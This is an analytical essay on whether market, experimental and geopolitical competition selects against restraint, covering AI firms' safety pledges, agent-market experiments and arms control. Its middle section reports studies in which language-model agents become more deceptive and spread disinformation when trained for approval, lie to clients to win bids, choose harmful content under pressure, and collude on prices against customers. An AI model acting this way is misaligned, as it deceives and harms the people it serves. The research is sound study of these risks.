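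Weak plants often shrink rather than close. Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) found that shifts in output from less productive plants to more productive ones contributed a lot to productivity growth in manufacturing industries over five-year periods, while plant openings and closings contributed very little. So a careful firm could lose most of its influence long before it went bankrupt, the outcome Anthropic says it fears.

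Later research on firms found that even this slower kind of selection is weak. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) covers manufacturing in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Industries became more productive mainly because firms learned, and much less because better firms took business from worse ones. In all four countries, a firm's productivity was only weakly related to its growth, though selection affected small and medium-sized firms more. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Baily and colleagues. This may be partly because Baily's group studied plants. When a company moves work from its worst factory to its best one, the better plant's share grows without any firm losing business to another.

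Winter's second requirement, that growth be tied to profit, also fits the evidence poorly. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi and colleagues, 2010) found that more efficient firms in Italy and France earned persistently higher profits, but that efficiency and profit had little or no connection with growth. Many owners evidently use their profits for something other than expansion.

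Market selection can be weak even among young firms, which have had little time to build up reserves. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed a representative group of new American firms. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but higher profits made no significant difference, and productivity and profits together explained only a modest part of the differences in survival. Selection was stronger in services, in low-technology industries and in industries not dominated by a few firms. Frontier AI is a high-technology industry with few firms, so if it follows the same pattern, selection there should be relatively weak.

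Early luck can also protect a weak firm. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an introduction to a set of papers on how firms evolve, describes models where competition takes a very long time to separate strong firms from weak ones, and weaker strategies persist because they were established first. In another model it describes, luck comes in long streaks and is occasionally extreme, so the very best results increasingly come from luck rather than skill, and selection can favour less skilled firms.

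None of this research measured safety or honesty, but it does show that competition usually doesn't eliminate firms with a moderate disadvantage, at least not within a few years.

### Why frontier AI may be different

Developing the most advanced AI costs an enormous amount before the first customer pays. Training a model costs about the same whether it then attracts a million users or a hundred million. A small commercial disadvantage can therefore put a company out of business.

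Suppose a developer earns $11 billion a year from its customers after paying the cost of serving them, and then a strict safety policy drives away a tenth of them. (The figures are invented.)

| | Profit if training costs $1 billion | Profit if training costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **All customers stay** | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| **A tenth of them leave** | $8.9 billion | −$0.1 billion |

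The loss barely affects the developer with low training costs, but the one with high training costs starts losing money. A policy that attracted a tenth more customers would double the second developer's profit, so high fixed costs strengthen selection for whichever policies customers prefer.

Investors can interrupt this process by paying for years of losses. The firm's growth then depends almost entirely on what investors expect it to earn in the future. Blume and Easley describe an extreme case in which investors judge everything correctly and can insure against every risk. Such investors would never fund a firm that failed to maximise profit, so selection would take place before the firm had sold anything. If some investors judge wrongly, a firm's survival depends on whether its investors survive. A careful AI developer can therefore last through a decade of losses if its investors believe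 safety will be profitable, but it can fail within one funding round if they stop believing this.

Selection is also less predictable when there are few firms. Among thousands of fish farms or saw-blade plants, chance events mostly average out. With only half a dozen AI companies, one leading researcher's resignation or one failed training run could affect a company's success more than its safety policy does. Selection could still have large effects, because losing a single careful company would remove much of the industry's caution.

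Fast imitation mostly weakens selection, because a careful company can soon adopt a rival's cheaper methods. Winter's requirement that firms follow stable rules is also hard to meet when companies change their policies often, as Anthropic does. Even among factories, Baily and colleagues found that five years was too short for entry and exit to matter much.

Founders can also protect a company from its shareholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangements in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through another company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in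 that company for 90 days.

Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote out Anthropic's managers for being too cautious. They can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Customers can still switch to a rival. The arrangement also protects whatever the people in control want, so a founder with 50.1% of the votes could keep a safety test or drop it, even if every other shareholder objected.

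### Pledges that mention rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, its voluntary policy for handling AI abilities that could cause severe harm. The update lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

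The last condition limits how far a race to the bottom could go. Suppose every developer's safeguards score 10 on some scale, and one developer then releases a dangerous system with safeguards of 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the others could drop to 5 but not below 4. The lowest score would fall further only if the careless developer cut its own safeguards again.

The condition about overall risk is weaker protection than it sounds. Once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little risk. Five developers could each reasonably decide that their own change made no meaningful difference, even if the combined effect was large. Each polluter on Alexander's lake could reason the same way about its $1 of damage.

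OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in advance. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Part of the old commitment is now one of those recommendations, so it depends on others.

Both changes are evidence of incentives, not of selection, but the evidence is less convincing because companies choose their own explanations. A developer with no rivals might also drop a promise that had turned out to be vague, expensive or impossible to measure, and blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting that. The evidence would be more convincing if companies weakened their commitments when a rival caught up and strengthened them when they were well ahead, but two policies can't establish such a pattern.

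### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic presents itself as a company focused on safety, and its revenue has grown rapidly, which would be surprising if the market quickly punished restraint. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports from a securities filing that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, which is still fast.

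The company also had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. The operating loss is poor evidence that safety is unaffordable, since Anthropic's policies were much the same when it made a profit the quarter before.

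By Alchian's test, a company that makes losses disappears. Anthropic can keep making losses as long as investors and lenders fund it. In its filing, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and its revenue will have to keep growing for a long time to cover them. If revenue fell short, the company would have a strong incentive to release models sooner, whatever its founders preferred.

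Anthropic's growth shows that a company with a reputation for caution can grow in this market, but not that caution caused the growth. Customers may have come for the coding ability of its models and hardly noticed the safety policy, or they may have trusted the company more because of it. A less cautious Anthropic might have grown even faster. The company also weakened its central promise in the same year, so it isn't a clear example of a firm that kept a costly constraint and prospered.

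Customers and courts affect which AI companies grow, and they don't all favour the same traits. A bank may pay extra for a model that reliably stays within its instructions, and courts can make careless companies pay damages. But the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models.

Nothing in this record shows that markets select against restraint. To show that, researchers would need to list each developer's constraints at the start, follow the developers that kept them, and find that these lost customers, money or staff to less constrained rivals with similar resources. Even then, with so few companies, the result could be due to chance. If two of five developers were careful, caution had no effect and every order of finish were equally likely, the careful two would still take the last two places one time in ten.

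## What have experiments with competing AI agents found?

In simulated markets of AI agents, researchers can rerun a competition many times, changing one rule at a time, to see how often careful developers lose. They can't do this with the real AI industry. The best-known experiment is *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained language models to win over audiences. The models became more persuasive and, in most cases, more likely to mislead.

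### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people commented on both and chose one. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini played all twenty, using short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

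El and Zou compared two ways of training on these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the version most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other version. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

A larger model, gpt-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories. In sales messages, it looked for deceptive or unfair claims. In election messages and social media posts, it counted any number that wasn't in the source as disinformation. This test misses lies that contain no numbers and counts a small error the same as a large fabrication. For example, one news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post said 80.

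The table gives the results from the paper's summary, with the rates behind them.

| Setting | Gain | Reported rise in misbehaviour | Rate before and after | Extra cases per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.28% → 2.60% | 3 |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.70% → 6.97% | 13 |
| Elections | 4.9% | 12.5% more populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 30.01% | 33 |
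| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 31 |
| Social media | 7.5% | 16.3% more encouragement of harmful acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 3 |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The rises in misbehaviour are relative to the starting rate. Deceptive marketing rose by 0.32 points from 2.28%, which is a relative rise of 14%. A behaviour can have a large relative rise and still be rare. Populist rhetoric has the smallest relative rise in the table but the largest absolute rise.

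Some rows also combine results from different models or training methods. The sales row pairs the gain from rejection fine-tuning with the rise in deception from text feedback, and the elections row pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's misbehaviour. The results change little when both figures come from the same model and method. Llama trained with text feedback gained 5.9 points in sales with 14.0% more deception, and 4.9 points in elections with 26.2% more disinformation.

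A worse problem with the 14% figure is that the whole rise comes from one scoring run. El and Zou had gpt-4o score the messages three times, and in the other two runs Llama's rate of deceptive marketing was 2.54% both before and after training. The 188.6% figure is much more consistent across runs, although a commenter on Language Log mocked its "spurious precision". In every run, Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media was between 1.6% and 1.8% before training and between 4.7% and 4.9% after it.

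Llama's rate of disinformation on the same task instead fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even as its posts became more popular. The rewarded traits also depended partly on who was in the audience. When El and Zou replaced the character sketches with bare facts such as age, education and income, the trained models won by larger margins in sales and elections, and deceptive marketing and populism still rose. But disinformation in elections was unchanged on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell slightly.

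Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices, but they saw only the two descriptions and never received a product that might disappoint them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

It is also unclear how much competition contributed to the result. Both versions in each training contest came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained its model for approval would presumably get the same change. No agent went out of business. The results are evidence about how training for approval changes a model, and competition may push developers to train that way. A supplier can also refuse to help. When El and Zou tried to train gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

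### Lying and harm under pressure

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents rewrite their own instructions. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its true abilities, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed. After one session, each agent reflected on what had happened and revised its strategy. When GPT-5 had no instructions about whether it could deceive, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%.

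There was no penalty for lying in this market, since the client couldn't check any claim and bidders had no long-term reputation to lose. Even without permission to deceive, each model made a false claim in at least 84% of its sessions before revising anything, so the contest increased lying that was already common.

When Ying and colleagues steered some agents towards honesty, Gemini won every contract. However, about 40% of turns still contained deception, and Gemini made more separate deceptive claims per session than unsteered agents typically did. No bidder was consistently honest, so the experiment can't show how such a bidder would fare. Ying and colleagues also call deception "evolutionarily stable", which normally means that no rare alternative can displace it once it is common. The experiment was too limited to test that, because each agent had only one revision and none was replaced.

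In Sakib, Haque and colleagues' *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose memes to post on simulated forums and earned points called karma. Harmful memes, such as those with slurs or invented claims about public figures, could earn a lot, but the simulation removed 30% of them, and on average they earned less karma than the alternatives. Although the instructions warned of removal, all ten models chose harmful memes more often when the agents were under pressure to hit a financial target or be eliminated, with an average increase of 14.8 percentage points.

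They did this from the first round, before they could have learned which choices earned more. In a tournament between the ten, the three agents with the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices. These agents gave up a constraint under pressure, apparently because they expected harmful choices to earn them more. Managers who share that expectation could weaken their safety rules even in a market that rewards safety.

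Sakib and colleagues also conclude that punishment doesn't deter agents, because they chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a clean round. But this comparison appears to pool agents with very different habits. The agents that post harmful memes most often will make up more of the rounds after a removal, whether or not removal affects them.

### A market that removes the losers

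In Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues' *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents went bankrupt. Twenty agents in each market, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to solve sums with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

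One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged agents 1 for every token (a small chunk of text) they wrote. In a control version without money, two randomly chosen agents were removed each round. The agents were never told the rules or their own results, so they couldn't respond to incentives.

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
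|---|---|---|
| **Fines for wrong answers** | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| **Charges for tokens** | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| **Random replacement** | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. This happened because Claude does hard sums better when it writes out the steps, and the surviving prompts discouraged it from doing so. One began "You are a silent calculator". An economist who knew only the payment rule would have predicted shorter answers, but might not have predicted that more of them would be wrong.

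The control version shows the effect of rewording without selection, which the Price equation assigns to copying. The control's rise to 67% could be chance, since there were only ten runs. If the rise was real, rewording favoured accuracy, and selection in the token market was strong enough to reverse that effect.

Selection in these markets was far harsher than any economists have measured among factories. With fines, an agent must be right 80% of the time to break even, because 100 − 500 × 20% = 0. At the starting accuracy of 37%, it loses an average of 215 per round and is bankrupt after five rounds.

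### When generosity spreads

The same kind of selection can spread generosity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which a donor gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so they can't return favours. But donors can see how much the recipient gave in the previous round, and how that recipient's partner had behaved in the round before. After twelve rounds the richer half survives, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

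Over ten generations, donations grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and shrank with GPT-4o (all models from 2024). Survival depended only on an agent's own wealth, but generous agents could still become rich because others gave more to those with a good record.

Even with Claude, this failed in two of five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the runs that succeeded. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so copying may explain part of the growth. In another version, agents could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of another agent's. This helped Claude's societies, but Gemini's agents did it in 14% of encounters and made each other poorer.

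*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas among 24 players, which included AI models and classic strategies such as tit for tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1 each. If one betrays and the other cooperates, the betrayer gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over five phases, high scorers multiplied at the expense of low scorers. The tournaments differed in how long the players could expect to go on meeting.

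Betraying an opponent who never forgives gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so it is worthwhile only if the players expect less than one further round. The table shows what happened to gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, which each began with two players.

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Further rounds to expect | OpenAI players at the end | Gemini players at the end |
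|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | one third | 0 | 16 |

In the shortest matches, Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves, while OpenAI's model cooperated in 96% and died out. Each tournament ran only once, so the extra OpenAI player in the long matches could easily be luck. Gemini's takeover is less likely to be luck, because defecting is expected to score better when matches are that short. AI developers who expect the race to have a permanent winner are in the same position as players in a short match.

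Agents can also ruin a shared resource without any selection. In Piatti, Jin and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, so when the lake is full the five can safely take 50 tons together. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river. GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, but the resource lasted a year in only 8 of its 15 runs. Most models usually exhausted it within a month or two.

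Piatti and colleagues think agents overuse the shared stock mainly because they fail to foresee how one agent's greed affects the group. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone took too much also helped. However, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this prompt also told them the largest amount they could take without shrinking the stock, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it themselves. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, though in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

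### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

Sellers who undercut each other until prices are close to costs are in a multipolar trap, and AI agents often escape it by keeping prices high. Simpler learning programs had already done this, but they often needed long training and rivals could sometimes exploit them, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Language models may have neither weakness. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites earlier findings that they collude faster and keep colluding when their instructions are reworded.

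Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers and checked whether the models' written reasoning matched what drove their prices. The model whose reasoning matched best still kept prices above the competitive level, so reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough to prevent collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that repeatedly improving the sellers' instructions made their prices steadier, and that the resulting strategies also worked in markets the sellers hadn't seen.

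Collusion is easier to disrupt when the sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that a seller with poorer market data can't reliably tell when a rival has cut its price, so its threat to retaliate isn't credible.

AI sellers do not always collude. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), some simulated markets collapsed because firms kept undercutting each other, and in others a single seller with many false identities flooded the market with fraudulent listings. Larger models were no better at avoiding these failures. But a fairly small model trained specifically to stabilise markets outperformed every leading model tested, and its presence helped even untrained competitors.

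### Who chose the winners?

In all of these experiments the researchers decided what counted as success, even where simulated customers picked the winners. They also decided what happened to the losers and whether bad behaviour was penalised.

| | What counted as success | What happened to losers | Could good conduct pay or bad conduct cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Audience approval | Retraining on the winning messages | The audience couldn't check claims |
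| Ying and colleagues | The client's choice | One revision of their own instructions | The client couldn't check claims |
| Sakib and colleagues | Karma | No retraining, only a threat of elimination | Yes, through removal of harmful memes |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Staying solvent | Replacement | Only in the market with fines |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Wealth | Replacement | Yes, through reputation |
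| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Points | Replacement | Yes, through retaliation |
| Piatti and colleagues | A lasting harvest | No retraining or replacement | Only through persuasion and a shared collapse |

Such experiments can show that a particular criterion produces a particular trait in a particular model. Pilgrim and colleagues give the clearest example, in which the same model became accurate under one payment rule and careless under another. Which criteria real markets will apply can't be established this way, and small differences in those criteria can matter a great deal.

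Suppose a market charged agents for tokens and fined them 500 for each wrong answer, but only when a customer checked it. An accurate agent from the experiment uses 283 more tokens per answer than a careless one, but is wrong 6% of the time instead of 90%. If customers checked every answer, the accurate agent would therefore save an average of 420 per answer in fines. At the experiment's price of 1 per token, accurate agents earn more only if customers check more than about 67% of answers. If tokens cost a tenth as much, checking 7% is enough.

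Customers can check a sum with a calculator, but many won't be able to check legal or medical advice, so the same model could face opposite pressures in different trades. Field data could show how often customers check and what they do when they catch a mistake. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that, for pricing agents at least, there is little public data because companies have only recently started using language models to set prices.

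## Do states that restrain themselves lose to those that do not?

Governments can change the laws under which firms compete, and researchers write the rules in experiments with AI agents, but states have no authority above them. If competition removes constraints regardless of what people want, it should do so most reliably among states. Many arguments for rapid AI development assume that it does.

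### The door that technology opens

The most careful version of the argument comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who in 2015 proposed a mechanism called "military–economic adaptationism". It has four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and each society can use it or ignore it.
2. One society uses it and becomes richer or better armed.
3. Sooner or later that society competes with the others for resources, or threatens them.
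4. The others adopt the technology too, or lose resources to the society that did.

Dafoe was answering scholars who rejected technological determinism, the view that technology drives history whatever people decide. The historian Lynn White had written that a new device merely opens a door. In a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". By then he directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

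Dafoe's main condition is that his claim applies at large scales. Someone who studies how engineers designed the bicycle will see arguments and failed designs, while someone who compares civilisations over many centuries will see their tools become steadily more powerful. Dafoe thinks both can be right, just as the wind explains ripples on the sea and the Moon explains the tides. The rivalry must also be intense and have time to work, because a society can go its own way until a stronger one arrives.

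Dafoe's test case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power in the early seventeenth century, brought gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns. They also wanted little contact with the outside world. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could from Western industry.

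The historian David Howell has shown that Tokugawa villagers kept many guns, largely to protect their crops from animals, contrary to Dafoe's claim that the Japanese lost the technology of firearms. Japan did stop competing to improve guns, but this did it very little harm for two centuries. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that an island is hard to invade, so the sea gave Japan what Alexander calls slack. When a fleet of warships finally put Japan under pressure, it survived by responding to that incentive and changing its policy.

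Dafoe's theory includes foresight of this kind. A government can imagine losing a war and change course before anyone attacks, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane to learn whether it works. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection". In his account, a threat affects people through their ability to foresee it, the same ability that Ricón, objecting to Alexander, said sets people apart from evolution.

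It also makes the theory hard to test. A government that buys a weapon it needs looks much like one that buys it out of groundless fear. Dafoe concedes that an observer could equally attribute the behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

Dafoe's other example, British electricity, has a problem with dates. Citing the historian Thomas Hughes, he says Britain kept its local power stations, which suited its taste for local democracy, until they became too expensive around the Second World War. The costs may well have forced the change, but the war didn't, because Parliament had already ordered a national grid in 1926.

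Other work suggests that the pressure to compete is real but varies in strength. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion by others, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly they compete. *No True Scotland* collects premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways, and argues that more paths are viable than people naively assume. It leaves open how much these cases reveal about the modern world.

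Dafoe says in the interview that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. He thinks it still matters, because a warning that a country is losing ground to an adversary can motivate reform at home. But he does not recommend giving in to this competition. He thinks AI could turn out badly even if every system did what its owner wanted, because the owners would include rival great powers. He therefore favours early work on AI that helps people and states cooperate.

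### How often do states die?

Scholars of international relations have long argued about a similar mechanism. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz compared states with firms in a market. States live under anarchy, meaning only that no government stands above them. Selection weakens or eliminates those that look after themselves badly. The rest copy what works for the most successful states and learn what others will tolerate, a process Waltz calls socialisation. He expected both processes to make competing states more alike, especially in how they fight.

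Waltz himself noticed a weakness in the comparison, which is that many firms die but few states do. A population with few deaths changes slowly. Suppose half of all states restrain themselves, and restraint raises a state's yearly risk of conquest from 0.1% to 0.2%. If no state ever changed its policy and no new ones appeared, the unrestrained states would need about 690 years to outnumber the others by two to one. If conquest were ten times as common, they would need about 70 years. (These figures are invented.)

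Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) measures how the risk that a state will cease to exist has changed. About half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, and most state deaths since then were violent. The conquest of whole states has been rare since 1945. Fazal attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, a coalition drove it out within months. States still overthrow foreign governments and seize pieces of territory, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014.

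Fazal also found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die. A country doesn't choose its neighbours, so many of these deaths are weak evidence of whether restraint is dangerous. Such deaths aren't selection against restraint under Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions, because geography caused them.

Even when one kind of state did displace the others, it took centuries. Hendrik Spruyt's *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) traces three kinds of organisation to the growth of trade in medieval Europe. France became a territorial state under one ruler, Italian towns became city-states, and northern towns formed the Hanseatic League, a trading federation that defeated the king of Denmark in 1370. The League held its last general assembly in 1669, and Venice stayed independent until 1797.

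Spruyt argues that territorial states prevailed partly because their rulers could standardise coins and measures and make promises that bound all their subjects. The Hanseatic League found this much harder because its member towns could ignore its agreements. Established states also preferred to deal with organisations like themselves, which helped determine which kinds of organisation survived. In this case, the ability to accept a constraint and enforce it was an advantage.

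In "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992), Alexander Wendt argues that the lack of a common government doesn't in itself make states enemies, and that they learn whom to fear from how they have treated each other. In a later article he observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. If Wendt is right, states can learn restraint from each other as well as learn to arm.

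A follower of Waltz would answer that friends can become enemies, and that one aggressor can force every other state to arm. Wendt agrees, but thinks the effect depends on when the aggressor appears, because states that already regard each other's security as their own can resist together.

Since 1945, a state that restrains itself has risked losing influence, markets or a local war much more often than its existence. The claim that restraint is hopeless therefore has to rest mostly on states' tendency to fear and imitate their rivals, which governments can affect through alliances and treaties.

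### Weapons that states gave up

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

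The United States went without biological weapons for two decades while the Soviet Union violated the ban on an enormous scale, and American restraint did the country no harm. Few historical cases come closer to testing whether states that restrain themselves lose. But germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American restraint held mainly because biological weapons were of little use to a country with better ones, and verification played no part. The norm against them may have helped keep the United States to its decision, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union, where some officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

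States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had made wide use of them. China had offered one for sale that year, and the United States was developing its own. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances or damage sensors. No inspectors check compliance. Armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. Many people found deliberate blinding abhorrent, and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for the ban. The weapon's low usefulness and the strong norm against it both favoured restraint, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

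Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since nobody doubts their power. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, international inspectors check that members without the bomb aren't diverting nuclear material. Inspections didn't stop Iraq, a member, from running a secret programme in the 1980s, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

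Alliances accounted for much of the remaining restraint. Japan, West Germany and South Korea could manage without a bomb because the United States promised to defend them, and Washington also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret nuclear weapons research. All four became rich without the bomb. Verification, protection and threats together sustained restraint, and a norm against acquiring the bomb developed alongside them.

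Proponents of Dafoe's argument can cite Ukraine as a strong counterexample. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances, and Russia attacked it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads and would have faced heavy pressure if it had tried to keep them, but other governments may still conclude that giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also kept their weapons. The treaty is therefore better evidence that strong states can stop a technology from spreading than that they will give it up themselves.

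AI has features that make each kind of restraint harder. *Engines of Power* argues that the most profound military changes come from general-purpose technologies such as steam engines, electricity and computers. Giving up electricity would leave a country weak at nearly everything, unlike giving up blinding lasers, which an army can do without. Governments would give up far less by limiting a particular use of AI, or the release of untested systems, than by limiting AI as a whole.

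Verification is difficult too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that inspectors can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

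### Is there a race with China?

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the American story of a race with China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. The actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He adds that many who promote the story benefit from it through investment or looser regulation.

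One of his co-authors gives examples in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website bankrolled by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder paid for some of the think tanks that influenced American policy on China.)

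A claim can be true even if people profit from it, so the evidence about China matters more. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the latest Five-Year Plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need to do. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

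The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is to accept most of this but add that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and that a government can change its plans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also lists signs that Beijing already treats AI as strategic, including a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China and official advice that AI leaders avoid travelling to the United States. Above all, Dafoe's mechanism doesn't require anyone to aim at superintelligence. If China puts ordinary AI into its factories and armed forces faster than its rivals do, they will feel the pressure anyway.

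This is a good argument for adopting AI widely, but a weaker one for skipping safety tests on the most advanced models. A country that is competing to install AI in factories gains little if its rival delays a frontier model by six months. The delay would matter far more if both sides were trying to reach AGI first and the winner kept a permanent lead. The evidence from China is thinnest for this kind of race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to pursue it, and in an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of them doubted that a race to AGI was under way at all.

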